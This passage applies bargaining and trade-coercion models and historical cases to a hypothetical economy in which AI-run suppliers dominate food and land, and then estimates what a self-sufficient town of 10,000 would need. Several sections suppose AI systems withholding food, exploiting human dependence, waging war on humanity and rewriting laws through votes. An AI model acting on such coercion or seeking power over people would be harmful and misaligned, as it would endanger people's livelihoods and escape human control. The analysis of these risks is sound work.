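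A supplier could also try to get the owner to give up her farm. It might sell food for 5, still making a profit of 4, until she decides that growing her own at a cost of 10 is a waste of money. Once she has sold the land and her tractor no longer works, the supplier can charge 50.5. If she compared only this year's prices, she would make the wrong decision.

In *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*, Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026) study a similar strategy between countries. A country such as China can gain by subsidising its exports, because cheap goods discourage other countries from keeping their own factories. Once those factories are too small to compete, the exporter's threat to cut off supplies becomes more frightening.

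In their model, a dominant country makes foreign businesses choose between meeting its demands and losing its supplies. Its power over a business is the gap between what that business earns by trading and what it would earn if cut off. The dominant country takes the whole gap, as in the final-offer column above, so the business keeps only what it would earn if cut off. The model also assumes that nobody can build an alternative after the supplies stop, so a government that wants one has to pay for it while trade is still going well.

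### The last few per cent of supply

Suppliers gain power very quickly as they approach complete control. Let w be the share of a country's spending on some imported input that goes to the dominant supplier. Let e be the elasticity of substitution between sources, which measures how easily buyers can replace one source with another. At e = 3, for example, a source that becomes 1% more expensive than its rivals loses about 3% of its sales relative to theirs. If the dominant supplier withdraws, the cost of the input rises by a factor of

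(1 − w)^(−1/(e − 1))

Clayton and colleagues use an elasticity of 6 for goods and 1.78 for financial services, which are much harder to replace. Their formula gives these increases:

| Share the supplier controls | e = 6 | e = 3 | e = 1.78 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.1 times | 1.4 times | 2.4 times |
| 85% | 1.5 times | 2.6 times | 11 times |
| 95% | 1.8 times | 4.5 times | 47 times |
| 99% | 2.5 times | 10 times | about 370 times |

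Raising the share of independent suppliers from 5% to 15% cuts the damage from 4.5 times to 2.6 times when the elasticity is 3. Clayton and colleagues conclude that a country can gain much of the available security by changing a small part of its trade, provided it focuses on inputs that one supplier controls almost completely. For human-held farms, these might be seed or tractor software.

The formula is less reassuring for humanity as a whole, because it describes one small buyer and assumes that the remaining suppliers keep their prices the same. If AI-run farms refused to serve a single town, the town could buy from human growers elsewhere, since wheat from one farm is a very good substitute for wheat from another. Food as a whole has no substitute, so if AI-run farms refused to serve anyone and human growers produced 15% of the world's food, there would be enough for roughly 15% of people,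 however much buyers were willing to pay.

Too much independence can also be wasteful. In the simplest version of the model, every country cuts itself off completely from the dominant supplier, and all of them end up poorer than if nobody had used trade as a threat. This happens because each country protects itself without considering how its withdrawal harms the others.

The dominant supplier loses too, so it can gain by committing in advance to demand less. An AI-run supplier might want to guarantee low food prices so that its customers would not build farms. Such a guarantee would be very valuable if it lasted, but if it did not, customers would have given up their alternative for a few years of low prices.

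### Who pays for the alternative

A country that would suffer less from a conflict has to concede less to avoid one. But the private businesses whose investments reduce that harm receive none of this benefit, so they invest too little. Kooi (2024), in *Power and Resilience*, calls this a missing market for bargaining power. For example, a farmer who keeps a spare field ready to sow may get his whole town cheaper food, but nobody pays him for that.

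Kooi recommends subsidising the capacity directly instead of restricting trade to protect it. On this reasoning, a town should keep buying cheap AI-made flour while paying its miller to stay ready. It should also prefer equipment that can expand production or change suppliers in a crisis. Kooi's example is a terminal that can receive gas from many countries, which is safer than a pipeline from one. A generator that runs on several fuels has the same advantage over one that needs a particular company's fuel.

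Households that decide separately may also give up a shared alternative too easily. If a mill costs 1,000 a year to run and 100 households share the cost equally, each pays 10. A supplier then offers flour for 9 to any household that stops using the mill. The first to accept saves 1. When half have left, the rest must pay 20 each, and the last ten would have to pay 100 each. Once the mill closes, the supplier can raise its price for everyone.

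Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026), in *The Targets of Geoeconomic Coercion*, analyse this problem for businesses that face a dominant country. Each business gives in without considering that its decision makes the alternative worse for the others. A government, or a council bargaining for the whole town, would take that effect into account.

But bargaining as a single body exposes the town to a different kind of pressure. Suppose the supplier also provides the town's medicine. It could threaten to stop the medicine unless the council closes the mill. That threat would not work against individual households that use the mill but need no medicine. In the model, a dominant country considers this advantage when deciding whether to pressure businesses or their government.

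### The fragmentation paradox

In the bargains discussed so far, the worst result of failure has been a lost sale. *The Fragmentation Paradox* (Mayer, Méjean and Thoenig, 2025) considers disputes that could end in war, and finds that a country which depends less on its rival makes smaller concessions but runs a higher risk of conflict.

In the model, each of two governments has private information about how much a war would hurt its country. The one that admits to more harm has to make a concession to keep the peace, so both have a reason to understate the harm. If they understate it too much, the talks collapse and war follows.

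Let a and b be the publicly known economic losses from war for the two sides, as percentages of their consumption. On average, the first side concedes

(a − b) / 2

and the chance of peace is

((a + b) / η)²

up to a maximum of 1. The Greek letter η (eta) measures how much the sides hide from each other. The concession depends on the difference between the losses, and peace depends on their sum.

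In an invented case with η set at 20, people would at first lose 14 in a conflict with AI systems, and the AI systems would lose 6. People can reduce their loss by building standby capacity while trade continues, which leaves the AI systems' loss unchanged. Or they can withdraw from trade, which reduces both losses because the AI systems no longer have much trade to lose.

| | People's loss | AI systems' loss | People's average concession | Chance of peace | People's expected cost |
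|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full dependence | 14 | 6 | 4 | 100% | 4 |
| Standby capacity | 10 | 6 | 2 | 64% | 2.4 |
| Withdrawal from trade | 12 | 4 | 4 | 64% | 4.4 |

The last column combines the concession with the average cost of the wars that break out, using Mayer and colleagues' formula. It leaves out the cost of maintaining the standby farms and the income lost by trading less. Wars in the model are relatively mild on average because talks fail mainly when both sides privately expect a war to cost them little.

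Standby capacity and withdrawal both raise the risk of conflict from zero to 36%, but only standby capacity reduces the concession. On these figures, only standby capacity is worth the added danger. If war might kill everyone, however, a 36% chance of it would outweigh any reduction in the concession.

Mayer and colleagues apply the model to the United States and China. They estimate that in the mid-1990s China was making concessions worth about 0.2% of American consumption to keep the peace. Those concessions had disappeared by 2015 as the United States came to rely more on Chinese goods.

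They then calculate how far the United States should raise tariffs on China. If they ignore the possibility of war, the best increase is 13%, because the tariff improves the terms on which Americans trade. Taking war into account lowers it to 8%. The best increase returns to 13% only if the chance of settling a dispute peacefully was already below about 60%. By the same reasoning, people who think conflict with AI systems is likely anyway would have more reason to reduce their dependence on them.

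These thresholds depend on η, which Mayer and colleagues had no good way to measure. They set it so that peace was certain in 2018, then tried less peaceful starting points. Trade also has a fairly small effect on the risk. Raising the cost of Chinese imports by 25% lowers the chance of peace by only about 3 percentage points, because most of the harm in the modeled war comes from destruction rather than lost trade.

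Damien Besancenot and Radu Vranceanu view separation more favourably in a 2026 model, which Vranceanu's business school, ESSEC, summarises in *Economic Decoupling and National Interest*. In the model, an attacker expects the defender to give up territory because it would lose too much trade by resisting. If the defender cuts some of that trade beforehand, its promise to resist becomes more believable, and the attacker may hold back. Similarly, a village with its own food could refuse to hand over its river when a village that depends on others for food could not.

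The strategy works only when the two economies are moderately connected. If they are barely connected, war would do little economic damage anyway, and if they are very closely connected, separating would do too much. The strategy is also unreliable when the attacker does not know how much the defender values the territory. The two models differ largely in the danger they address. Besancenot and Vranceanu worry about an attacker who expects no resistance, while Mayer and colleagues worry about two sides who both understate how much war would hurt them.

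### How AI systems differ from rival states

All these models assume that each side has something the other wants. The food buyer could offer up to 100, but someone with no wages, savings or land has nothing to offer. The supplier then loses nothing by refusing to deal with her, so bargaining skill would not help her. A farm would feed her even without a deal, and in this case that matters more than its effect on the price.

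They also assume that neither side can simply take everything. *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (Goldstein, 2025) uses a standard model in which two sides either divide some resources or fight over them, destroying part of the total. Suppose there are 100 units, each side has an even chance of winning, and war destroys 20. Each side expects 0.5 × 80 = 40 from fighting, so both prefer any deal that gives people between 40 and 60.

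If AI systems had a 99% chance of winning and war destroyed only 1 unit, people would expect about 1 unit from fighting, and the AI systems would reject any deal that left people more than about 2. Goldstein therefore limits his analysis to AI systems roughly as powerful as humanity, and says such models don't apply to people stepping on anthills.

It is also unclear who would do the bargaining. One reader of the online introduction to *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* objected that there would probably be no single human side or AI side. Goldstein replied that his argument needs only one AI system, or a group acting together, with enough power to compete with human states. Many separate AI systems might compete to sell food, which would help buyers. But they might be unable to make a promise that bound them all, in which case an agreement with one would not stop another from bidding for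 the same fields. Another reader thought AI might be more like a hurricane than a rival, with nobody to negotiate with.

Uncertainty would probably be greater between people and AI systems than it is between states. Goldstein points out that a test score is a poor guide to an AI system's chances in a war, and that there are no past wars between people and AI systems to learn from. Hidden information has a large effect in the model used by Mayer and colleagues. With the losses still at 14 and 6, raising η from 20 to 25 lowers the chance of peace from 100% to 64%, the same fall that reducing dependence caused.

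AI systems might be better than states at making promises that others can check. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* lists interpretability tools, which examine how an AI system works inside, as one way to make commitments verifiable. The model covers bargaining among AI systems, however, and people would need to be able to use and trust the tools themselves. Verifiable commitments could also hurt buyers, because a supplier that could prove it would never improve its offer could make a credible final offer, which human bargainers usually cannot do. A buyer whose farm produced food at a cost of 10 would then pay 10, even if she could eat her own food throughout the talks.

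A promise is harder to rely on when one side is rapidly becoming stronger. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) treats preventive war as a result of this difficulty. A side that expects to weaken may fight now because it does not believe its rival will keep today's agreement after growing stronger. Goldstein expects the problem to be severe with AI systems, whose abilities could improve suddenly. A town might use its standby farms to win a 20-year contract for cheap food, then find after five years that the supplier no longer feared losing the town's business.

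Some concessions also change the balance of power. Goldstein gives the example of the Golan Heights, high ground that would give whoever held it a military advantage. Giving up farmland could do the same in a dispute over food. If the buyer with the farm settled this year's dispute by handing over her fields, she would have no alternative to buying food next year, and the price could rise from 10 to 50.5.

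## What happened to people who had land to live on

In theory, workers who can feed themselves can turn down bad wages. The end of slavery in the British Caribbean tested this, because some freed people could find land to farm and others could not.

### Freedom with and without land

Britain ended slavery in its Caribbean sugar colonies on 1 August 1838, and many freed people left the plantations at once. According to *Outside Options, Coercion, and Wages* (Dippel, Greif and Trefler, 2015), about half or more had gone in many colonies by early autumn. Many came back by spring because they could find no other work, but wages had jumped and stayed high until about 1845. By 1848 wages had fallen back to their level before emancipation.

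How long people could hold out depended a good deal on geography. VoxEU's *Labour coercion and outside options*, a summary by the same three economists, compares Barbados with neighbouring St Vincent. Barbados is low and flat, so sugar grew almost everywhere, and plantations owned more than 95% of the land. In St Vincent, sugar grew around the coast. The hilly interior was fertile but too high for sugar, and the Crown still owned 70% of the island.

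This difference hardly mattered during slavery, because enslaved people could not settle in the hills. After 1838, freed people in St Vincent could farm there, legally or not. Freed people in Barbados had only small gardens that belonged to the planters. A planter could evict a worker who refused to cut cane, and constables arrested those who would not leave. Colonial laws also kept people from moving to another island.

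### How planters closed off the land

Planters had a reason to care about land they did not farm. Dippel and colleagues explain it with Nash's bargaining formula, which gives a plantation worker a wage of

(1 − θ) × V + θ × F

V is the value of the sugar a worker produces, F is what she could earn on the best land still open to her, and θ (theta) is the planter's bargaining strength, between 0 and 1. Suppose V is 100 and θ is 1/2. If she could earn 60 on a plot in the hills, her wage is half of 100 plus half of 60, or 80. If the government closes the better plots and the best one left would earn her only 20, her wage falls to 60. The planter gains 20 a year from each worker without planting any more cane.

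Planters dominated the legislatures, the courts and the police, and used them to treat a worker's use of a cottage and garden as a promise to work all year. That included harvest weeks of about 90 hours, when her own crops also needed picking. If she left early, the planter could evict her and destroy her crops.

Colonial governments kept Crown land off the market, or sold it only in large lots or at high prices. In Trinidad the Crown owned 83% of the land and sold none of it until indentured workers had arrived from India in large numbers. Colonies also banned people from pooling their money to buy a plantation and divide it or run it together. A similar ban today would rule out most of the cooperatives and land trusts that people might use to keep farmland.

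Taxes made small farms less attractive. A smallholder with five acres could pay more tax than a planter with 500, according to *The Rents From Trade and Coercive Institutions* (Dippel, Greif and Trefler, 2016), an earlier draft of the study. After 1869, Jamaica's government repossessed 18,000 acres of small farms for unpaid taxes. Planters also wanted low tariffs on imported food, since cheap imports undercut the crops that smallholders grew for sale.

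Many people squatted on abandoned estates or Crown land. Every colony responded by repeatedly passing laws against trespass and vagrancy. Local magistrates, many of them former plantation overseers, treated trespass as theft and could jail someone for setting foot on an abandoned estate. In 1865 a trespass case against a villager who had grazed an animal on such an estate set off the Morant Bay rebellion in Jamaica, which left about 600 people dead.

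### Wages where planters lost power

Each colony sent London a yearly book of statistics. Dippel and colleagues used these books to build a record of wages, exports and imprisonment in 14 colonies from 1838 to 1913. They measured the planters' power by sugar's share of exports. In 1838 every colony exported little besides sugar. By 1913 five colonies, including Barbados and Antigua, still depended heavily on sugar, and another five, including Grenada and the Virgin Islands, had given it up.

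The price of sugar fell by three-quarters over the period. Across the 14 colonies, wages showed no relationship to sugar prices, although sugar employed so many people that wages should have fallen with it. Dippel and colleagues found two effects that cancelled out. Their main estimates, converted from logarithms into percentages, are that cheaper sugar by itself lowered wages by about 21%, while the complete loss of the sugar industry, and of the planters' power with it, raised them by about 55%. Wages therefore fell in colonies that kept sugar but ended about 22% higher in colonies that gave it up, where imprisonment also fell by roughly half.

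In the Virgin Islands, for example, hurricanes wrecked the plantations, and sugar prices were too low to make rebuilding worthwhile. Many planters abandoned their land, and freed people raised livestock on small plots of their own. Within 20 years, plantation wages there had risen about 2.7 times relative to those in Barbados.

Cause and effect could run the other way, since high wages might have ruined the planters. To check, Dippel and colleagues looked only at the part of sugar's decline that hurricanes and unsuitable land could explain, because wages could not have caused either. The results were almost the same. The 2016 draft uses a different test, based on how much uncultivated land a colony had and how much Britain spent on its navy in the Americas. Planters relied on the navy to put down revolts, and naval spending in the Caribbean fell from £600,000 in 1838 to £200,000 by 1870.

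The size of the effect is much less certain than its direction. The 2016 draft estimates that a complete collapse of the plantations would have doubled wages. The VoxEU summary estimates a 60% gain when planters lose only half of their power, and attributes about three-quarters of that gain to weaker coercion. Wages rose 38% more in Grenada than in Barbados over the whole period, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *An Early Episode of How Corporate Profits Shaped Labor Markets*.

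Imprisonment is also a rough measure of coercion, because it includes ordinary crime and leaves out evictions and unfair taxes. But about two-thirds of court cases in Grenada between 1850 and 1890 concerned the kinds of coercion planters used against smallholders and workers, so the measure is probably fairly accurate.

Fertile hill land was worth most to freed people once planters could no longer keep them off it. Jamaica had 2,114 small freeholds in 1838 and almost 112,000 in 1890. As smallholders and squatters took over former sugar land, their share of the island's exports rose from about 10% in 1850 to 39% in 1890.

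### Reserves that made labour cheaper

Employers can also pay workers less when those workers have a plot of land. The sociologist Harold Wolpe argued in 1972 that this had happened in South Africa. *The historiography of segregation and apartheid*, by Beinart and Dubow, explains that his argument became central to radical accounts of racial segregation.

South Africa's Natives Land Act of 1913 barred Africans from buying or occupying land outside reserves that covered about 7% of the country. Men from the reserves went to the gold mines for a year or so at a time, then returned to families who grew part of their own food. Suppose a family needs 100 a year to live and grows food worth 40. The mine can pay the man 60 and the family will survive. Without the plot, the mine would have to pay him 100. His relatives also look after the children, the sick and the old, which saves the mine and the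 government more money.

If the family grew all it needed, the man could stay at home unless the mine offered something better. Wolpe therefore argued that cheap labour required farms productive enough to support part of a family but too poor to support all of it. The 1913 law helped preserve that partial support by stopping white buyers from taking reserve land. Other rules limited each man to one plot, which made it hard for successful African farmers to build up enough land to live without wages.

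African farmers had not always been so poor. Many grew crops to sell in the late nineteenth century, until deliberate policy destroyed them as a class in the twentieth, according to *Articulations of kinship and capital in Southern African anthropology* (White, 2025). A legal reservation for human farmers, like the one Korinek and Stiglitz proposed, could similarly protect people's land while keeping their plots too small to live on.

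Some of Wolpe's best evidence comes from the employers themselves. The Chamber of Mines, which represented the mining companies, told an official wage inquiry that it could hire unskilled men for less than other industries paid only if the men kept going home. Otherwise, it said, their "subsidiary means of subsistence would disappear" and they would settle near the mines "with increased requirements".

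The mines also recruited nearly all their African workers through the Chamber's organisations, so a man had little chance to use one mine's offer to get better terms from another. Caribbean planters had less control over hiring. They often bargained with workers individually, and workers on a plantation could strike together.

### How much the reserves really contributed

Long before Wolpe wrote, some people disputed the idea that the reserves subsidised the mines. Material published by the South African Institute of Race Relations, SAIRR (1943), put the average income of a family of five living off the reserves at £30 a year and concluded that there was no subsidy, because mine wages were the only support for many people who lived there.

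The wage inquiry that heard from the Chamber reached a similar conclusion in 1944. *Conditions of employment of natives on the Witwatersrand gold mines*, a summary of its report, says that a migrant's income fell short of his cash needs even after the inquiry allowed for the food his family grew. This weakens the claim that farming made up the difference, but the reserves could still have affected wages, because the mines could use them as an excuse for low pay whether or not the harvest was enough.

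Wolpe thought the subsidy was disappearing. Crowding and soil erosion reduced harvests, and by the late 1940s nearly a third of families in the Ciskei, one of the reserves, had no land to plough. Wolpe saw apartheid, which began in 1948, partly as an attempt to keep labour cheap by force once farms in the reserves could no longer do it. The government banned strikes by African workers and gave itself wide powers to order them from one area to another.

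Wolpe's figures for falling harvests are less convincing. Simkins (1980) quotes them in *Agricultural production in the African reserves of South Africa, 1918-1969*, a paper that tests the claim against farm censuses. According to Wolpe, the reserves produced 3.7 million bags of maize in 1934, 1.2 million in 1936 and 3.0 million in 1939. A fall of two-thirds followed by a recovery within three years looks more like bad weather than steady decline.

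By the 1970s, money was flowing the other way, from wages into farming. White describes fieldwork in Lesotho and the Transkei where the households that farmed most successfully were often those with the best access to wages, because they could buy livestock and equipment. This fits Wolpe's view that the old arrangement had broken down, but it also means that a family could lose its farm if a worker lost a job.

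Other historians objected that Wolpe gave Africans too small a part in their own history. Beinart and Dubow note that in the early years some chiefs sent men out to earn money for firearms to defend their independence. Many families also wanted their men to come back, and men's authority over women kept women at home to work the land. The system therefore served some people in the reserves as well as the mines, although women did much of the unpaid work.

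Not all miners wanted to go home, however. *Challenging cheap-labour theory* (2008), a study of coal mining between about 1890 and 1950, found that a high proportion of coal miners settled around the mines, and that more coal and gold miners would have done so if the authorities had let them. Laws that kept workers' families away from the mines may therefore have mattered more than the food those families grew.

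Wolpe's reasoning suggests that a government that paid people just enough to survive might reduce the payment if they had small plots. If a family needed 100 units of income and grew food worth 40, the government could cut its payment from 100 to 60. The family would work all year on its plot and end up no richer, though it would still have some food if the payments stopped.

### Qatar's imported cows

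Qatar was far richer than any Caribbean smallholder, and its dispute was about foreign policy. On 5 June 2017 Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Bahrain and Egypt cut ties with Qatar, accusing it of supporting terrorism, which it denied. Saudi Arabia closed Qatar's only land border, which about 40% of its food had crossed. The four countries then made 13 demands, including that Qatar close the broadcaster Al Jazeera and a Turkish military base.

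Shoppers emptied some supermarket shelves in the first days. Turkey and Iran quickly sent food, and shipping companies that had used Dubai sent their cargo through Oman instead. There was no famine, but food prices in July were between 4 and 5% higher than a year earlier.

Qatar had bought most of its fresh milk from abroad, much of it from Saudi Arabia. In July 2017 a Qatari company, Baladna, began flying in dairy cows from Europe. It eventually kept more than 20,000 of them in cooled sheds in the desert. Within about a year Qatar could produce all the fresh milk it needed, and in 2019 Baladna began to export.

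Baladna sold shares to the public in late 2019 at a price that put the whole company's value at about $520 million, or roughly $190 for each of Qatar's 2.8 million residents. This value is only a rough guide to what the farm cost to build. Other parts of the response cost far more. The credit-rating agency Moody's estimated that the government spent $38.5 billion supporting the economy in the first two months, much of it to replace money that foreigners had withdrawn from Qatari banks.

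Baladna's farm replaced Qatar's dependence on imported milk with a dependence on foreign workers and foreign feed. Qatar has little water or grazing land, so the farm had to import most of its feed. But Qatar could buy feed from many countries, and feed keeps much longer than fresh milk, which spoils so quickly that a supplier next door had been hard to replace.

The blockade ended in January 2021. Qatar agreed to drop legal cases against its neighbours, but Al Jazeera kept broadcasting and the Turkish base stayed open. Qatar gave up very little, but it is hard to credit its new dairy for that, because imports had refilled the shops before the dairy could supply the country. Qatar also had hundreds of billions of dollars in savings and went on selling gas to Asia. Turkey sent troops, and the United States kept its largest air base in the region in Qatar. Kuwait's ruler, who was mediating,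 said in September 2017 that military action had been averted.

The new dairy probably made it easier for Qatar to wait, and it reduced the harm that another border closure could do. Qatar also kept sending gas through a pipeline to the UAE, which relied on the gas to generate electricity. Qatar could have retaliated by shutting the pipeline, so the UAE had a reason not to let the dispute get worse.

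### Land, labour and law

People in these cases differed in what they owned, what the other side wanted from them and who made the laws they lived under.

| Case | What people had to fall back on | What the stronger side wanted | Who made the law | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barbados after 1838 | Gardens that planters could take back | Their labour | Planters | Wages fell with the price of sugar |
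| Virgin Islands after the hurricanes | Small plots of their own | Their labour, but less of it each year | Planters, with less and less power | Wages rose sharply relative to Barbados |
| South African reserves | Enough land for part of their food | Their labour, cheaply | A parliament that white voters controlled | Mine pay stayed below what a family needed |
| Qatar, 2017–2021 | Gas, savings and other suppliers | Political concessions | Qatar's own government | Qatar made few concessions |

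Land helped workers most when it could feed a whole family and the government could not easily drive them off it. Qatar had hardly any good farmland, but its opponents could not pass laws inside its borders, and it could buy food from other countries.

Unlike the planters and mining companies, a digital majority might not want human labour at all. When freed people left the plantations in 1838, planters did not have enough workers to cut the cane. Refusing to work would give people no such leverage in an economy where machines did everything.

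AI systems would also have no reason to drive people off the land just to make them work, but they might have a use for the land itself. Caribbean smallholders did best where the sugar industry had collapsed and planters had abandoned their estates. If machines' demand for land kept rising, smallholders would be more likely to face the same pressure as people in Barbados did.

People could still put pressure on AI-run suppliers by refusing to buy, as long as those suppliers wanted their money. When the border with Qatar closed, Saudi dairies lost their customers there for more than three years, and some of those customers had got used to local milk by the time it reopened.

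People could also refuse to lease their land. A single owner could not demand much, because the tenant could rent the field next door. Owners would have to refuse together, or own something hard to replace, such as a site beside a river or a large power line. They would also need a government that let them act together and respected their right to refuse. Caribbean planters responded to such refusals by rewriting the laws on tenancy, trespass and tax, and AI systems with enough votes could do the same.

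## Whether a separate human community could supply itself

A town of 10,000 people that refused to trade could grow enough food fairly easily in a mild, rainy climate if it had tractors, fertiliser and fuel. It would struggle much more to produce those inputs, and it probably could not make some of its medicines at all.

### Land for food

The average New Zealander eats about 8,700 kilojoules (2,080 kilocalories) of food a day, including 81 grams of protein. Boyd and Wilson (2025), in *Resilience to abrupt global catastrophic risks disrupting trade*, calculated the smallest area that could supply this for one person if a disaster stopped world trade. At the yields of New Zealand's commercial farms, it would take 156 square metres of potatoes, which is smaller than a tennis court, or 226 square metres of wheat with a few carrots.

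A more varied diet takes more land. *Carrying capacity of U.S. agricultural land* compares ten diets, accounting for food losses and the land that livestock need, and finds that they take between 0.13 and 1.08 hectares per person. According to the magazine Ensia (2016), the current American diet takes the most, at 1.08 hectares, while three vegetarian diets, one of them vegan, take 0.13 to 0.14 hectares.

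Much of the land used to produce the American diet is pasture that could not grow wheat. *Cropland Footprints of Australian Dietary Choices* counts only cropland, adjusted to the world's average quality. Feeding the average Australian adult takes 7.1 square metres of this cropland for each day's food, or about 0.26 hectares for a year's. Australians who ate better and used less land needed about 0.15 hectares.

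| Diet | Hectares per person | Hectares for 10,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| Potatoes only, New Zealand yields | 0.016 | 156 |
| Wheat and a few carrots, New Zealand yields | 0.023 | 226 |
| Vegetarian or vegan, United States | 0.13–0.14 | 1,300–1,400 |
| Average Australian diet, cropland only | 0.26 | 2,600 |
| Current American diet, including pasture | 1.08 | 10,800 |

Other estimates are lower. *Five U.S. Dietary Patterns and Their Relationship to Land Use, Water Use* estimates that a person's food for one day takes 1.82 square metres of land on a vegan diet and 5.17 on the current American one, or about 0.07 and 0.19 hectares over a year. According to Our World in Data, the world would need 1 billion hectares of farmland instead of 4.1 billion if everyone were vegan, which is about 0.12 hectares for each of 8 billion people. A figure of 0.13 hectares therefore seems sensible and slightly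 cautious for a plant-based diet. The town would need 1,300 hectares, a square about 3.6 kilometres on each side.

A community can sometimes feed more people from its land by keeping animals than by eating a vegan diet. In the American comparison, the country's farmland could feed the most people on a vegetarian diet with dairy, and two diets with some meat could also feed more people than the vegan one. Cows can turn grass on a steep hillside into milk, while a vegan community would leave the hillside unused.

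Gardens alone would not feed a town. Boyd and Wilson studied Palmerston North, a New Zealand city of 91,800 people, using aerial pictures of 96 house plots and a sample of its open spaces. The average plot had 150 square metres of open ground, but a person living on peas, the best garden crop they found, would need 292 square metres because gardens yield less than farms. Even if residents planted three-quarters of the suitable ground in their yards, parks and sports fields, they could feed only a fifth of the city. Feeding everyone else would take at least 1,140 hectares of potatoes grown outside the city.

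### Water, power and warmth

A person drinks two or three litres of water a day and can live decently on about 100, including washing and cooking. The town would need 1,000 cubic metres a day, which a few good wells could supply.

Crops need far more water. Boyd and Wilson note that crops may take 5 litres per square metre a day in dry weather, which comes to 65,000 cubic metres a day on 1,300 hectares. Rain would supply most of this where summers are wet. In a dry region, the town would need a large reservoir or a river, and would depend on whoever controlled the river upstream.

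Pumping household water takes little power. Lifting a cubic metre of water by 30 metres with a pump that wastes half its energy takes about 0.16 kilowatt-hours. The household supply would need about 7 kilowatts on average, less than many electric showers use. Irrigating every field in a dry spell would take about 440 kilowatts. A mill that ground 2,300 tonnes of wheat a year, enough to feed the town, would need about 18 kilowatts.

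Heating takes most of the energy. People in Britain each use roughly 1,300 kWh of electricity and 5,000 kWh of heat a year at home. If the town's residents used the same amounts, heat pumps, which draw warmth from outside air or soil, could provide each person's heat with about 1,700 kWh of electricity. Each person would then need 3,000 kWh of electricity a year, and the town would use 3.4 megawatts on average.

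Its generators would have to be larger than that, because none run at full power all the time:

- Solar panels in a cloudy country produce about 11% of their rated power over the year, so the town would need about 31 megawatts of them. In December they might produce only a quarter of their yearly average, just when people needed the most heat.
- Wind turbines that average 30% of their rated power would have to total about 11 megawatts, or four turbines of 3 megawatts each.
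- A hydroelectric dam that averages half its rated power would need a capacity of about 7 megawatts.

Wind and solar would also need a backup. Diesel generators would burn around 160,000 litres to meet a week of average demand, about 570,000 kWh. Boyd and Wilson put tractor fuel at 43 litres a hectare for wheat and 118 for potatoes, so farming all 1,300 hectares for a year would use between 56,000 and 153,000 litres. A town that stored only enough diesel for its tractors could use it all in one cold, windless week.

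Residents could burn wood instead. If a hectare of managed woodland grows 5 cubic metres of wood a year, and a good stove delivers three-quarters of the wood's heat, each person would need about two-thirds of a hectare. The town would need some 6,700 hectares, five times the area it needed for food. Better insulation and heating only one room per house would greatly reduce the area needed.

### Storage for a bad harvest

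A person living on wheat would eat about 230 kilograms a year, so the town would eat 2,300 tonnes. It would need 1,150 tonnes in reserve to cover the loss of half a harvest, and a full year's supply to cover two such losses in a row. A year's supply would fit in a silo about 15 metres across and 17 metres high.

The town could fill the silo by sowing a tenth more land than it needed. This would add 230 tonnes in a normal year, so the half-year reserve would take five years to build and the full one ten. Residents would eat the oldest grain first and replace it after each harvest.

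Wheat suits this purpose because it keeps for several years if it stays dry. Potatoes take less land but rot within a year. A community that chose crops only to save land might run out of food each spring before the new harvest. This town's food reserves would last longer than the world's, which typically last four to seven months, according to *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture* (Moersdorf, Rivers and colleagues, 2023).

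### Countries that could feed themselves

Very few countries produce everything their people should eat. *Gap between national food production and food-based dietary guidance* (Stehl, Vonderschmidt and colleagues, 2025) compares what 186 countries produced in 2020, minus animal feed, seed, waste and industrial uses, with the Livewell diet, a set of recommendations from the conservation charity WWF. It covers seven food groups: starchy staples, vegetables, fruit, dairy, meat, fish, and legumes with nuts and seeds.

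Only Guyana produced enough of all seven food groups, and China and Vietnam produced enough of six. More than a third of countries produced enough of two or fewer. Qatar was one of six countries that produced enough of none, although its new dairy farm could already supply all the fresh milk its shops sold.

These results are more relevant to healthy eating than to survival. Only a quarter of countries produced enough fish, but a country that lacks fish can feed its people on beans. Starchy staples such as grain and potatoes matter most in an emergency, and 45% of countries grew enough of those. Stehl and colleagues also point out that a country with low output may be able to grow more, because its farmers may have stopped growing a crop that was cheaper to import. But current output is a good guide to how a country would cope in the first year or two after trade stopped.

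Neighbouring countries could fill some of these gaps for one another. Trade within economic unions would raise the average country's score by only about a quarter of a food group. Trade within larger world regions would add 1.4 groups and mostly benefit islands. Several small enclaves could also eat better by trading among themselves, especially if they had different soils and climates.

Most of the world's population could not rely on crops grown nearby. Even if every harvest went first to the people who could reach it most easily, only 11 to 28% of people, depending on the crop, could get their usual amount from within 100 kilometres. For 26 to 64%, the crop would have to travel more than 1,000 kilometres. Most of Europe and North America could get wheat, barley and rye from fields less than 500 kilometres away, while much of sub-Saharan Africa would have to bring them in from up to 5,000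 kilometres away.

People could shorten these distances by changing what they eat. The figures are based on current diets, so a Nigerian city whose residents eat bread counts as far from its food even if cassava grows nearby. African farmers could also raise their yields considerably. But densely populated places have too little farmland nearby. A town of 10,000 could choose a good site, but a city of 10 million would need 1.3 million hectares, equal to a square 114 kilometres on each side, as well as the lorries and fuel to bring in the harvest.

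### How far up the supply chain to go

A farmer who grows his own wheat still needs a tractor. The tractor needs bearings, the bearings need hard steel, and the steelworks needs ore, furnaces and electronic controls. Each step takes more people and specialised machines than the one before. A town of 10,000 could not make all of this, but it might not have to if its stockpiles lasted longer than the disruption.

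The table gives rough figures for how long each input keeps and whether the town could replace it.

| Input | How long a store lasts | Could 10,000 people make it? |
|---|---|---|
| Control software with a remote licence | Until the licence expires, perhaps a month | Seldom, but manual controls can often replace it |
| Diesel | About a year, longer with additives | Yes, from oilseed, with a small refinery |
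| Medicines | One to five years for most | Only a few simple ones |
| Seed | A few years, or decades in a freezer | Yes, except for hybrids |
| Nitrogen fertiliser | Several years if dry | Partly, by growing clover and beans |
| Spare parts | About ten years for rubber, decades for metal | Only simple ones |
| Solar panels | 25 to 30 years in use | No |
| Phosphate | Indefinitely | No, but sewage can replace most of it |

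Fuel is one of the easier problems. By Boyd and Wilson's figures, a hectare of canola, a kind of oilseed rape, yields about 1,228 litres of biodiesel. The town could fuel its tractors from 46 to 125 hectares, plus 5 to 15% more for the fuel used to grow the canola. It would also need methanol and a chemical such as lye to turn the oil into biodiesel, although mechanics can convert some older diesel engines to run on plain vegetable oil.

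Draft animals need no refinery, but they may need more land than the canola. Moersdorf and colleagues assume that one ox or cow can work 5 hectares, so the town would need 260 animals. They could live partly on straw and rough grazing, but if each also needed a hectare of good land for feed, they would take up 260 hectares, roughly two to five times as much as the canola.

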